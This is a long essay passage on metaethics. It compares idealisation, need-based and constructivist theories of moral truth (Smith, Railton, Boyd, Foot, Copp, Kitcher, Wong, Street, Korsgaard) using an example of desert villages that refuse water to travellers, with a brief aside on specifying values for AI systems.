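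Smith needs convergence because people who argue about reasons seem to be arguing about the same subject. If idealisation led the woman from Desert A and the man from Desert B to different desires, each would have their own reasons and their argument would be confused. Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind people take themselves to be discussing. His evidence that they would converge is that moral argument has often produced agreement, including on questions like slavery that once divided people deeply.

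Sobel, in "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999), doubts that Smith has given enough reason to expect rational agents' desires to converge. One reason for doubt is that there may be more than one way to make a person's desires coherent. Suppose a villager cares about his neighbours and occasionally feels a twinge of pity for strangers. He could make his desires more coherent by caring about everyone, since a general concern for people would explain both feelings, or by suppressing the pity and caring only about his neighbours. No fact about the world seems to determine which he should do. Past agreement gives little support for expecting convergence either, because the people who came to agree may have been influenced by the same upbringing or political pressures.

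Jaffro argues against Smith that people weigh reasons for their moral responses, but not for seeing a colour. Smith could answer that weighing reasons is part of being fully rational. But if weighing them well requires moral judgment, Smith's account is circular.

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a procedure of this kind, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a powerful AI system. The system would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed. The procedure includes everybody's wants and corrects for character as well as ignorance.

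An AI adviser built this way would work out what people would want if they were better informed, whereas a robust realist would want it to detect moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. The difference matters most if people's informed wants conflict, because there could still be a fact for the second adviser to find. Lu (2026) suggests in *Meta-ethics and AI* that AI systems capable of moral reflection might converge with humans on some judgments if there are universal moral truths, but this possibility does not show that there are any.

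Choosing the procedure also involves a moral choice. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that assuming human values form a utility function, which ranks every outcome on one scale, is already a normative commitment. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A designer can leave some options unranked, but Spizzirri points out that the system must still pick one when it acts.

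### Which correction condemns Desert B

If the people of Desert B refuse travellers water because they wrongly believe that strangers carry disease, information alone would change their minds. Other villagers may never have thought about what it is like to die of thirst, and vividly imagining it would change theirs. But a villager could have the perfect forecast that Sobel asks for, knowing all the facts and imagining the traveller's death perfectly, and still prefer to keep the water for his goats.

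On Railton's theory, the villager acts wrongly because everyone's interests count equally. The traveller's interest in staying alive is much greater than the villager's interest in a single drink for his goats, so refusing is wrong in Desert B for the same reason as in Desert A. Firth's requirement that the observer be disinterested has a similar effect, provided that a normal observer would care about the traveller. Smith has no separate requirement of this kind, so he has to hope that the villager would come to care about strangers if he made his desires coherent. If fully rational people would not agree about this, Smith's theory gives no verdict.

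The requirement to count everyone's interests equally does not come from the villager's own informed wants. Railton includes it because he thinks it is part of what makes a point of view moral, and a villager could reject it while accepting every fact about thirst and wells. The verdict also depends on the sum of everyone's interests. If thousands of villagers had a deep and fully informed need to keep strangers from their water, their combined interests might outweigh one traveller's life. The rescue principle would still require them to help, as long as the burden on each of them was small.

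Railton's account of social pressure gives little reason to expect the custom to change. Travellers arrive separately, and those who survive move on, so they have few chances to organise. Unless enough villagers took up travelling themselves, the custom might last for centuries and be wrong the whole time.

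## Moral truth fixed by the needs of people and societies

Railton worked out what was good for Lonnie by asking what a fully informed Lonnie would want for him, but a doctor could have found that Lonnie needed fluids just by examining him. Some philosophers therefore set informed wants aside and base morality directly on needs.

Here, a need is something a person will be seriously harmed without. A diabetic child needs insulin even if she hates injections, whereas a burglar needs a crowbar only as long as he wants to break in. People can also have needs that nobody knows about. Sailors died of scurvy for centuries before anyone had heard of vitamin C, so they needed it but could not have wanted it. If moral truth depends on needs, a whole community can also be wrong about it, and we can explain how without imagining improved versions of its members.

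Some needs are psychological. Most people need company, and a lonely man may need it even if he has convinced himself that he is better off alone. Such needs depend on what human minds are like, but not on what anyone thinks about morality.

Scurvy is obviously a serious harm, but it is not always clear what else counts as one. Someone who says that people need privacy, or a say in how they are governed, may be relying on a view about what a good life contains. A theory that explains morality by needs requires a way to identify those needs without assuming the morality it is supposed to explain.

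### Boyd's cluster and Foot's oak

In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Boyd treats what human beings need as a question for research. He expects the list to include food and medical care, but also love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, and recreation. In moderation, the things that satisfy these needs tend to support each other. For example, people who work together often become friends, and friends look after each other in illness. Boyd thinks certain social arrangements, such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education, help these goods continue to support each other. He identifies moral goodness with the whole cluster of goods, including the arrangements that sustain it, so an act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes this cluster.

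Boyd compares goodness to a biological species. There is no one feature that every tiger must have, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. But tigers' usual features occur together because of ancestry and breeding. Boyd thinks goodness is likewise a real kind of thing, even though nobody can define it in a sentence.

On Boyd's account, giving water to a traveller in either desert is good because it meets an urgent need and helps to sustain trust between people who may need each other later. Desert B's approval of refusing does not change this. However, the account works best when the goods support each other. If a village could protect its own health and friendships only by neglecting outsiders, some parts of the cluster would conflict with others, and it is unclear whether Boyd's definition determines which should take priority.

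Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) compares human virtues with the roots of an oak. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots because it is tall and heavy and would otherwise blow over. Shallow roots are therefore a defect in an oak, though they might be fine in a creeper, and this doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to oaks. Animals that live in groups can also have defects in how they treat each other, such as a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. Human beings depend on each other more than wolves do and need to be able to rely on promises. Foot concludes that a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him has the same general kind of defect as an oak with shallow roots.

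The usual objection is that nature also produces unpleasant traits. Males in some species kill their rivals' young, which can help them reproduce, and if human males were disposed to do this, it seems Foot would have to call it a virtue. She replies that human good involves more than survival and reproduction. Someone who chooses not to have children, for instance, need not have anything wrong with them. The reply is sensible, but it makes the comparison with oaks less useful, because botanists can say what an oak needs without deciding what makes its life worthwhile.

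Foot could say that someone in Desert B who feels nothing for a dying traveller lacks a concern that human beings need to find in one another. But wolves do not hunt for other packs, and a village that looks after only its own people might seem to be living a natural human life. This is hard to settle by studying one human being at a time.

### Copp's society-centred theory

David Copp bases morality on the needs of whole societies. Copp (1995) first presented the theory in *Morality, Normativity, and Society*, and Copp, in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, later revised it. The idea behind it is that people who live together need a shared moral code in order to get along, deal with common problems and cooperate, and that some codes do this better than others. The original version has three steps:

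1. A moral claim is true only if a corresponding standard is justified.
2. A standard is justified for a society if it belongs to the moral code that the society would be rational to choose.
3. A choice is rational for a society if it serves the society's needs, along with its non-moral values if it has any.

A standard is a rule that can be put as a command, such as "Do not torture anyone!" Although commands are neither true nor false, the claim that torture is wrong can be true. On Copp's theory, it is true if the rule against torture has the right status. Similarly, he holds that wearing a hat indoors is impolite if there is a local rule against it and following local rules helps to make social life pleasant. A moral rule needs a different status, because it can be popular without being justified.

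Copp describes that status in the second and third steps. He thinks all societies have the same basic needs. A society needs to keep its population going from one generation to the next, maintain cooperation and harmony among its members, and have peaceful relations with its neighbours. It can't meet these needs unless its members can meet their own, so individuals' needs also matter.

For Copp, the justified moral code is the one a society would be rational to choose, even if its members have never chosen it and might reject it. He gives the example of a society whose members firmly believe that birth control is wrong, although a code that permitted it would serve the society's needs better. On his theory, they are mistaken, and may remain so for a long time. He ignores the society's existing moral values when he works out which code is justified. Given human psychology, people must be able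 to come to follow the code, but they need not be inclined to follow it now.

Copp later dropped rational choice from his theory. If a moral standard is justified because choosing it would be rational, then the standard of rationality also seems to need justifying, perhaps by a further standard, and so on. In his revised version, a moral standard is justified if it belongs to the code that would best enable the society to meet its needs and promote its non-moral values. David Braybrooke, who had suggested this change, sees Copp as the heir to a tradition running from Thomas Aquinas to Rousseau, on which moral truths depend on what "enables people to live together in thriving communities". Copp accepts most of the comparison, but he doubts that one can remove God from Aquinas's theory without losing what is central to it.

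### Why the theory is both realist and relativist

On Copp's theory, wrongness is always relative to a society. He compares this with weight, which is relative to a gravitational field, so an object weighs less on Mars than on Earth. The object's weight on Mars is still a fact, and an astronaut can be mistaken about it. Similarly, an act may be wrong relative to the code justified for one society and permissible relative to the code justified for another, and people in either society can be mistaken about which code is justified for their own.

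This makes Copp a relativist. He also counts as a realist by his own definition. *Morality in a Natural World* defines moral realism as the view that there are moral properties, that some things have them, that moral words refer to them, that moral claims express beliefs about them, and that they are as real as any other properties. He is a naturalist as well, because he thinks we learn about these properties from experience.

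The traditional definition of realism also requires moral truths to be attitude-independent, a requirement that is not on Copp's list. His theory nearly meets it, because a society's needs do not depend on its members' moral beliefs or their feelings about a particular rule. A society's non-moral values are an exception, since they presumably consist of long-standing attitudes. But Copp thinks that societies mostly lack such values, so they make little difference.

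Copp (1997), in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, says that his theory, although it is relativist, allows some things to be wrong without qualification. This could happen if every society needs the same rule. The rule against torture is a good candidate, because it is hard to imagine a society that would do better if its members were free to torture one another. Whether any rule is universal in this way is an empirical question. Braybrooke argues that some rules probably are.

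### Could a society need something vile?

The philosopher Anton Leist complained that Copp's theory has "nasty" implications. If a society's needs determine what is right, it seems that torturing innocent children would be right in a society that needed to do it.

Swan (2004), in *Copping out on the Anything-Goes Objection*, explains Copp's reply and borrows it to defend the theory that morality depends on God's commands. Copp thinks that the objection confuses two claims:

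- If our society had needed child torture, its justified code would have permitted child torture.
- The code that is actually justified for our society permits child torture in any society that needs it.

Copp accepts the first claim, because it follows from the theory, but denies the second. The code that would best serve our actual needs condemns torturing children, and he thinks it condemns this in any society, whatever its needs. In *Morality and Society*, Copp (1998) says that moral claims are contingent but most likely "morally necessary". They are contingent because societies could have had different needs, and morally necessary, as he seems to understand it, because our justified code would not make an exception for societies with different needs.

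Swan concludes more generally that moral beliefs can conflict with other moral claims but never with a theory about what makes moral claims true. If critics say they object to the first claim itself, he thinks they are just disagreeing with the theory and have not given an argument against it.

This seems too quick, because a theory about what makes moral claims true implies moral claims once we add some facts. Suppose that a small society can have peace with a powerful neighbour only by handing over an innocent woman whom the neighbour's king hates. If this society's needs justify a code that requires handing her over, then the theory implies that doing so is right relative to that society. Many people are more confident that it would be wrong than they are of any theory in metaethics, and that seems to count against the theory.

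Copp has a better reply to this kind of case. A society has to choose a code, not a single act, and a code that let people sacrifice any innocent person who became inconvenient would make everyone less secure and less willing to cooperate. The justified code would therefore probably forbid handing her over. But this reply depends on the facts. If the society could restrict the practice to a small minority whom nobody else identified with, it might do little harm to everyone else.

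### Who belongs to the society?

At River, travellers can drink from the bank, so a rule that made the locals fetch water for them would serve no need. In Desert A, there is a reasonable case for a rule of sharing, because the villagers presumably cross the desert themselves sometimes and need to drink from other people's wells. They also need peaceful relations with the communities that travellers come from. Desert B's circumstances are the same, so its needs are too. Its people approve of refusing water, but Copp ignores moral values like this one when he works out which code is justified. So if refusing is wrong in Desert A, it is normally wrong in Desert B too, and the people of Desert B are mistaken in the same way as the society that condemns birth control.

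The theory does not guarantee that refusing is wrong in either place, though. If the villagers never travelled, traded with nobody and lived too far away for anyone to take revenge, a code that let them refuse strangers might serve their society as well as one that made them share, or slightly better in a dry year. The traveller would need the water just as much, but his need would matter only so far as it affected the society, a condition the rescue principle does not have.

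Copp has two ways to resist this. The first is to count the traveller as a member of the society. Barbosa (2015), in *Pode o naturalismo reducionista de David Copp acomodar o realismo*, quotes Copp's definition of a society, which is roughly a population that lasts for several generations and is linked by a fairly closed network of friendship, kinship and cooperation in raising children. A society extends as far as the widest distinct system of interaction through which its people get what they need to live. If desert villages depend on each other's wells and caravans, they may all belong to one society, which would then include a traveller from another village but not a lost explorer from overseas.

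The second is to say that outsiders can matter without being members. Copp claims that people from other societies, animals and even parts of the environment may have moral status that does not derive from anyone else's. This seems possible if we distinguish what a rule says from why the society needs it. A village might do best with the rule "Help anyone who is dying", perhaps because children who learn to be kind to everyone grow up to be better neighbours. Somebody who followed the rule would help the explorer for the explorer's sake. But the rule would still be justified by the village's needs, and many people would say that the explorer's thirst is reason enough to help.

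Leist (1997), in *For Society*, makes the general objection behind this, which is that Copp should not put society at the centre of moral philosophy. A society cannot suffer apart from the people in it. Copp's theory considers individual needs, but it gives priority to those that affect how well the society works. His UC Davis profile, *David Copp*, describes a principle he defends elsewhere, that justice requires a society in favourable circumstances to enable its members to meet their basic needs. This principle protects members more directly, but it also makes it more important to know who is a member.

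Slavery shows why it matters who counts as a member of a society. Slaveholders often treated the people they enslaved as outsiders, but a society cannot be allowed to meet its needs just by deciding that some of its people don't count. Copp's definition helps because enslaved people worked in the system that produced everyone's food and had families and friends within it, so their owners could not exclude them by decree. They might still have counted for less in the theory than they should if the society could have met its needs while denying them freedom.

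### Kitcher on the purpose of ethics

Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), also thinks that morality has a function, but he looks for it in history. Our distant ancestors lived in small groups. They cared about each other enough to live together, but their care was unreliable, so one of them might keep all the meat while an ally went hungry. Such cases, which Kitcher calls altruism failures, led to quarrels, and people had to spend a lot of time making peace. At some point our ancestors began to agree on rules, teach them to their children and punish those who broke them. Kitcher concludes that ethics is a social technology that people invented to repair altruism failures.

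A new technology, such as a plough, is progress if it works better than the old one, even if nobody can describe a perfect version. Kitcher similarly counts a change in a society's moral code as progress if the new code is better at repairing altruism failures. He then explains moral truth in terms of progress, rather than the reverse. Roughly, a moral claim is true if people would adopt it through progressive changes and keep it through all further ones.

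The abolition of slavery is an important test of this account, which counts abolition as progress because slavery was an altruism failure on an enormous scale. A realist might instead say that abolitionists discovered a moral fact that had always existed. Kitcher considers John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker who felt uneasy after writing a bill of sale for an enslaved woman and later campaigned against slavery. Kitcher argues that nothing in Woolman's description of his life looks like the discovery of such a fact. Woolman came to respond to people whose wishes those around him ignored.

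Kitcher thinks the underlying problem for ethics is that people fail to respond to each other, and that quarrels are a symptom of this failure. A slaveholder could object that slavery did not need repairing because it kept order. He might have a point if the function of ethics were to prevent quarrels, since enslaved people who are terrified of their owners seldom quarrel with them. But force can suppress quarrels without making people respond to each other.

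It is harder to explain why the original function of ethics should guide us. People have since used moral codes for many other purposes, including keeping kings in power, and the codes may have served those purposes very well. Kitcher accepts that the functions of ethics can conflict, but recommends returning to the original one, partly because we still live with people we don't reliably care about. I may agree because I already think people should respond to each other's needs, but in that case the history has not given me a reason to think so.

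For the same reason, Kitcher can easily prefer Desert A to Desert B, as long as travellers are among the people whose needs the code is supposed to address. Letting a man die beside a full well is a clear altruism failure, and Desert B would make progress by adopting Desert A's custom. However, the first moral codes were for members of the band, and a band could repair all its own altruism failures while ignoring the thirst of outsiders. Kitcher can reply that once groups begin to live and trade with each other, they face the same problem on a larger scale.

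### Wong's several true moralities

David Wong agrees that morality has functions, but he doubts that they determine a single best code. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) he argues that morality mainly serves to make cooperation possible and to help individuals live worthwhile lives. Human nature limits how a morality can do this. For instance, people are unlikely to go on helping others who never help them, so every adequate morality needs some norm of reciprocity. It must also be justifiable, without relying on falsehoods, to the people who live under it. This condition rules out a code that makes one group serve another because the first is supposedly stupid, and it rules out most of the usual defences of slavery.

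Several moralities can meet these conditions. One society may give great weight to family duties, so that a daughter ought to turn down a good job abroad to care for her parents. Another may give more weight to individual freedom and permit her to go. Family ties and freedom both serve real human needs, and Wong thinks there may be no fact about which society has the right balance, in which case both moralities are true.

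This is a stronger form of relativism than the one Copp's theory usually leads to. On Copp's theory, societies that differ in what they ought to do normally differ in their circumstances, whereas Wong's allows two societies in the same circumstances to have different true moralities because they give priority to different values. Desert B's practice of turning everyone away would probably still fail, because its own people must sometimes need help on the road and could hardly expect it. But two villages that shared their water could both be right even if they had different rules about whether a guest or the host's elderly mother should drink first.

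Wong's view is plausible about daughters and guests, but less so when members of a society disagree about its priorities. A daughter who values her freedom may ask why the morality of the people she grew up among should apply to her, and on Wong's own account, human needs do not settle the question.

### Moore's open question

Moore's open question argument applies to all theories that identify moral properties with facts about needs. Even if a rule against lying belongs to the code that best serves our society's needs, it still seems sensible to ask whether lying is wrong.

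One reply is that the argument would also rule out correct definitions that are hard to recognise. Students can understand the word "circle" and still wonder whether a circle is the set of points in a plane at a given distance from a centre. Boyd can also use the naturalists' reply about water and H2O, because he claims only that people who talk about goodness are talking about his cluster, not that they have it in mind.

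These replies defeat the argument as a claim about definitions, but it has another version. *Naturalizm moralny i trzy stopnie normatywności* (Copp, 2009) describes an opponent who says that, for any natural property, it remains an open question whether things with that property deserve special weight in our decisions. Wrongness seems different, because anyone deciding what to do has to take it into account. The comparison with water does not answer this objection, because a liquid can be H2O without mattering to our decisions.

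Copp makes a similar argument against Boyd and Railton. They hold that facts about goodness influence us only because human beings happen to care about such things. But people also happen to like sweet things, so Copp thinks their view would make sweetness normative, just as goodness is. He argues that a naturalist has to explain what makes moral properties different. A defender of Boyd could reply that more depends on moral properties, since we can live without sugar but not without food, friends or cooperation. This explains why goodness is more important to us than sweetness, but it does not obviously explain why we *ought* to pursue goodness.

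Copp thinks a moral rule prescribes what we should do because it is part of the code that enables us to live together. In his view, the question whether it is rational to follow that code is about how moral and rational standards are related, and neither kind needs to be justified by the other. A naturalist can also reply to the opponent that people sometimes ask whether they should pay attention to morality at all. If that question is open, then being able to ask the same sort of question about a property is no evidence that the property is not moral. This reply seems right, though it will disappoint anyone who hoped that moral facts would rule out the question.

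### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have a different argument against naturalists who rely on the comparison with water. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers is XYZ instead of H2O, but people also call it "water". Putnam argued that a word like this refers to whatever its speakers have been in contact with, so their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H2O. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local says "Water is XYZ", they do not disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

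Boyd gives a similar account of "good", on which the word refers, roughly, to whatever property has regulated people's use of it over time. Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to assess each other. The property that regulates these words on Earth has to do with good consequences, but on Moral Twin Earth it has to do with following certain rules, perhaps because people there feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do.

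If a visitor from Earth said that it was right to break a promise to save five lives, and a local said that it was wrong, it seems obvious that they would disagree. But if moral words worked like "water", they would not disagree, because "right" would refer to one property on Earth and to another there. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not work like "water", so this kind of naturalism is mistaken about what those words mean.

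Copp (2000), in *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, denies that the Moral Twin Earth argument threatens moral naturalism, although he thinks it is hard for moral naturalism to explain why moral claims are normative. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, reply that his attempts to avoid the argument only make the difficulties clearer.

A supporter of the society-centred theory could say that moral words have the same meaning on both planets. They refer to the code that best serves the needs of the society in question. If the two planets' societies have the same needs and similar circumstances, the visitor and the local are arguing about the same thing, and one of them is probably wrong. This answer would be good if the planets differed only in what people believed, but Horgan and Timmons also describe a difference in psychology, and people who feel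 more guilt might do better with a stricter code. The visitor and the local would then both be right about their own societies, just as two people could give different weights for the same object and both be right if one of them was on Mars.

Copp also thinks that people who call an act "wrong" both ascribe a property to it and express disapproval of it, which may help here. The visitor and the local could then have opposed attitudes towards breaking the promise, even if both had true beliefs about what their own societies needed. That gives them something to argue about, especially if they have to decide together whether to break it. But this is less than Horgan and Timmons wanted to explain, because the visitor and the local would still not contradict each other. A naturalist who relies on Copp's idea has also accepted the expressivist's account of why they seem to contradict each other.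 By contrast, if the woman from Desert A and the man from Desert B disagree about whether refusing water is wrong, Copp's theory implies that they normally cannot both be right, because the two deserts have the same needs and the same kind of people.

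## Moral truth fixed by each agent's own values

The daughter in Wong's example may ask why the morality of the people she grew up among should apply to her. The American philosopher Sharon Street would answer that this morality gives the daughter reasons only if it follows from the daughter's own values. Street's theory applies in the same way to all reasons, including moral ones.

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defines constructivism by the agent's practical standpoint and not by a procedure such as Rawls's. A procedure is then at most a device for working out what follows from that standpoint. Her definition of a reason, slightly reworded from the version quoted by Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, is:

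> X is a reason for agent A to do Y if and only if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons.

Street also thinks that being a reason consists in passing this test. Railton, by contrast, said that Lonnie-Plus's wants only reflect facts about what is good for Lonnie. Guardo classes Street's view as subjectivist because what A has reason to do depends on what A in fact values. It differs from simple subjectivism because A can sincerely judge that something is a reason and be wrong.

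Street's theory needs standards of scrutiny, but she cannot use any that hold independently of what people value. She thinks some standards are part of valuing itself. Suppose a herder says he has every reason to reach the coast by Friday. He knows the Thursday caravan is the only way to get there, yet he sees no reason at all to join it. On Street's view, he doesn't really judge that he has reason to reach the coast. Standards like this apply to anyone who values anything, but everything else depends on what a particular person happens to value, which is why philosophers call her constructivism "Humean".

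### Laura and the tuna

Hopster uses the example of Laura to explain how people can be wrong under this theory. Laura thinks that the bluefin tuna in a dish is a reason to order it, but she may not know that the species is endangered. If she cares about getting her facts right, when she finds out she can say that she was mistaken when she ordered, not just that she has changed her mind.

Or she may know that the species is endangered and believe that people shouldn't order endangered species, but fail to connect the two while she reads the menu. Her judgment about the dish is then inconsistent with a principle she already holds.

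She may also lack imagination. Her parents regularly ordered tuna, and she has never wondered whether there were reasons not to. If she values being a person who looks for considerations she hasn't thought of, then by her own standards she should have wondered.

Hopster works out what Laura has reason to do by asking what she would judge if she were ideally coherent, imaginative and informed. This is another form of idealisation, but Hopster offers an answer to Enoch's question about why anyone should correct people's wants. On this view, Laura should check her facts because she already cares about doing so.

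The answer works only for people who care. A diner who prides himself on never looking anything up seems to make no mistake by his own standards when he orders in ignorance. Street could reply that anyone with an end needs means that achieve it, so a man who wants to be cured has reason to find out which medicine works. This is a good reply about facts, but it gives a man who is happy with his habits little reason to be imaginative.

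As with Smith's theory, an agent may also have more than one way to become coherent. Laura could order something else or give up her principle about endangered species. If the rest of her values favour neither, there may be no fact about what she has reason to order.

Hopster also describes Louis, who wants to preserve the species and thinks Laura has reason not to order the tuna. Berker objects that on Street's theory, whether she has such a reason depends on her own values, so Louis seems to be in no position to judge. Hopster replies that Louis can know a good deal about her values, especially if they grew up in similar circumstances, and can notice implications she has missed. This explains how Louis could be right, but he may not have meant to say anything about Laura's values. If he learned that nothing she cares about counts against eating the tuna, he would probably still think she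 shouldn't eat it.

Jaeger raises a related objection about a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism and thinks that even then he was wrong about what he had reason to do. On Street's theory, what he had reason to do then depends on his values at the time. Hopster replies that those values, thought through with all the facts, may already have implied that his racism was wrong. This is quite likely, given how heavily racism relies on false beliefs. If they did not, Hopster finds it peculiar for the man to criticise his earlier self for missing a reason he could not have found. But the man is probably horrified that he had such values, not that he failed to work out what they implied.

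### Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity

Korsgaard also starts from the agent's point of view, but she argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that philosophers regard this Kantian version as the most ambitious kind of constructivism, because it makes moral obligations binding on all rational beings whatever their interests or desires. In lectures published in 1996, Korsgaard argued roughly as follows:

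1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. As long as they are asking, they need a reason before they can go ahead.
2. A person answers such questions by relying on a "practical identity", a description under which she values herself, such as mother, doctor or guardian of a well.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she had none she would have no reasons and could not act.
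4. Her need for a practical identity does not come from being a mother or a guardian. It comes from being human, that is, from being a creature that needs reasons in order to act.
5. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must also value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are not private, so she must value the humanity of other people as well.

Suppose a guardian in Desert B turns travellers away because that is what guardians do. If he asks why it matters what guardians do, he may answer that a person has to stand for something. Korsgaard thinks he has then found a deeper identity, as a creature who must live by some conception of himself. If he denied that this mattered, he would have no reason to think that being a guardian mattered either. Korsgaard later reformulated the idea in *Valuing Our Humanity*, saying that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely,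 and so as worth pursuing, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves.

Korsgaard does not think that consistency alone takes us from the fifth step to the sixth. If my humanity makes my desires reasons for me, consistency requires me to admit that yours makes your desires reasons for you. But we could both admit this and remain enemies. She therefore thinks that reasons must be shareable, much as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there could not be a language only one person could ever understand. If someone I am tormenting asks how I would like it, I can't hear the question as mere noise. I realise that in his place I would think my tormentor was obliged to stop. I would think so just because I am a person, so I have to accept that he can oblige me too.

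However, a person can understand a demand without accepting it. The guardian may understand the traveller fully, and admit that he too would resent being refused, without agreeing that the traveller's thirst gives him a reason to do anything. Korsgaard observes that people normally seem to need a reason to ignore each other, rather than a reason to take notice. That is true of most people, but an egoist can accept it as a fact about human psychology.

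### Street's objection

Street thinks the argument fails before it gets to other people. The claim that the guardian "must" value his humanity could mean two things. It could mean that he has a reason to value it whatever else he values, but then Korsgaard has assumed a reason that does not depend on his values, a kind constructivists are supposed to do without. Or it could mean that nobody counts as an agent unless he takes something to be a reason. Street compares this with the claim that nobody is a parent without having children, which is true but gives nobody a reason to have any.

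She also doubts that the guardian can settle whether his humanity matters by setting aside more and more of his values. If he sets them all aside, he has no basis for an answer, and if he keeps some, the answer depends on which ones.

A Kantian could reply that some means are necessary for every end, since people must be alive and have some freedom in order to do anything. Street accepts that a person with an end has reason to take the necessary means to it, so she seems committed to saying that every agent has reason to stay alive, whatever he values. The reply is ingenious because it uses only what Street already grants, but it proves little. A man whose only aim is to kill himself has reason to stay alive only until he does it. A guardian who reflects on what he needs for all his ends will notice that he needs water, but his need is no reason to give it away. The Kantian still has to show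 that other people's needs give an agent reasons, so the argument depends heavily on the sixth step.

### Agreement between standpoints

If Street is right, no substantive moral judgment follows just from valuing something. Moral judgments can still be objective in Hopster's sense of standpoint-invariance. A judgment is more objective in this sense when it follows from more varied standpoints.

The table describes five hypothetical people who know all the relevant facts and have coherent values. Each has many values, but the table lists only the most important one.

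| Who, and what they value most | Torturing people for fun is wrong | One ought to give water to a dying traveller | One ought not to eat bluefin tuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herder: his own village | Follows | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| Nurse: the relief of suffering | Follows | Follows | Does not follow |
| Merchant: profit and a good name | Follows | Follows | Does not follow |
| Hermit: purity of soul | Follows | Follows | Follows |
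| Zoologist: the survival of species | Follows | Does not follow | Follows |

We may suppose that the zoologist is keeping the water for the last wild goats in the region. All five standpoints support the judgment about torture, three support the one about water, and two the one about tuna. The five people can have different reasons. The nurse objects to torture because it hurts, while the merchant may object because nobody trades with a torturer. His objection would be less reliable if he could torture people in secret.

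Objectivity in this sense comes in degrees, which Hopster sees as an advantage because people in experiments treat some moral claims as more objective than others. He also uses the idea to explain why people press their moral views on each other but do not much mind if others dislike their favourite ice cream. Louis believes that Laura's own values require her to leave the tuna alone, so he has a reason to go on arguing with her.

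However, Hopster doesn't say how to measure the variety of standpoints, and counting them is not enough. If we add ten more merchants who deal in different goods, thirteen of the fifteen standpoints support giving water, but they are not much more varied than before. The hermit and the zoologist have very little in common, so their agreement about tuna might be more impressive than agreement among a dozen merchants. To measure variety exactly, we would need to know, for instance, whether caring about souls differs more from caring about species than caring about one's village differs from caring about profit. It is hard to see how to answer that without first judging which differences between values matter.

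It is also unclear which standpoints count. A judgment that follows from every human standpoint might not follow from the standpoint of some other possible creature. Street and Hopster expect a good deal of agreement among humans, who share an evolutionary history and many needs. Street points out that somebody could in principle think that infanticide is laudable, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Human values are quite similar compared with everything a creature might conceivably value. But this agreement depends on how humans happen to have evolved, and philosophers can easily imagine an agent who does not share human values.

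### Caligula

The best-known agent of this kind is Caligula, who values torturing people for fun. Gibbard (1999) named him after the Roman emperor in *Morality as consistency in living*, an article on Korsgaard's lectures. If Caligula knows all the facts, has plenty of imagination and is perfectly coherent, and his judgment in favour of torture survives scrutiny from the standpoint of everything else he values, then on Street's theory it is true that he has reason to torture people.

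Street accepts this result. She thinks it seems absurd mainly because we fail to imagine such agents properly. If we imagined them properly, she writes in a passage Hopster quotes, they would look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being."

Street makes a similar point about Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He will happily schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid slight discomfort on another day. Parfit thinks this is plainly irrational, but it matters how the man feels when Tuesday arrives. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises Street, reports her observation that if he starts to care at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war with each other. If he doesn't mind the agony even as it happens,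 it is much less like ordinary agony, and his choice is less obviously a mistake.

This way of defending eccentric agents seems less successful for Caligula. The man in Parfit's example does strange things to himself, so it makes sense to ask whether they are bad for someone like him. But Caligula's victims are ordinary people, who suffer as anyone would, however strange his psychology is.

Hopster also doubts that our intuitions about a creature so unlike anyone we have met are good evidence, and he thinks that ordinary moral thought may not imply that such a creature is mistaken. He distinguishes the imaginary Caligula from the historical one, who was probably wrong by his own values, since he had a reputation for killing on a whim and nothing suggests that he was especially reflective or well informed. Hopster adds that other people can have excellent reasons to stop the imaginary Caligula,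 because their own values condemn what he does.

Finally, Hopster suggests that in the most extreme cases it makes sense not to regard such agents as moral agents. This could exclude Caligula's standpoint from the range that determines how objective a moral judgment is. But if we exclude him because he approves of torture, we should expect all the remaining standpoints to condemn it.

A realist will say that these replies concede too much. The historical Caligula may have been confused, but curing his confusion might only have made him more methodical in his torture. It also seems strange to have to study Caligula's values, rather than what happens to his victims, to find out whether he has reason to stop. Kantymir (2016) argues in *Varieties of Objectivity* that personal values do not adequately account for the authority of moral claims. When we hear a parent berating a child, we want the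 parent to stop because it seems wrong to speak to anyone like that, not just because it upsets us. Kantymir thinks we should take seriously Parfit's idea that reasons come from outside the individual. But she finds his appeal to rational intuition unconvincing, and she agrees with Street that moral truth should not be too remote from the point of view of people deciding what to do.

Street can still call Caligula cruel and support locking him up, but she cannot say that he has overlooked a reason to stop. This is a significant disadvantage of her theory, because many people feel sure that he is mistaken. She has to explain why they feel sure even though, on her view, they are wrong. Some people will not mind, because telling Caligula about such a reason would not make his victims any safer, but the realist claims that he is mistaken, not that he could be persuaded.

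### Desert B, one villager at a time

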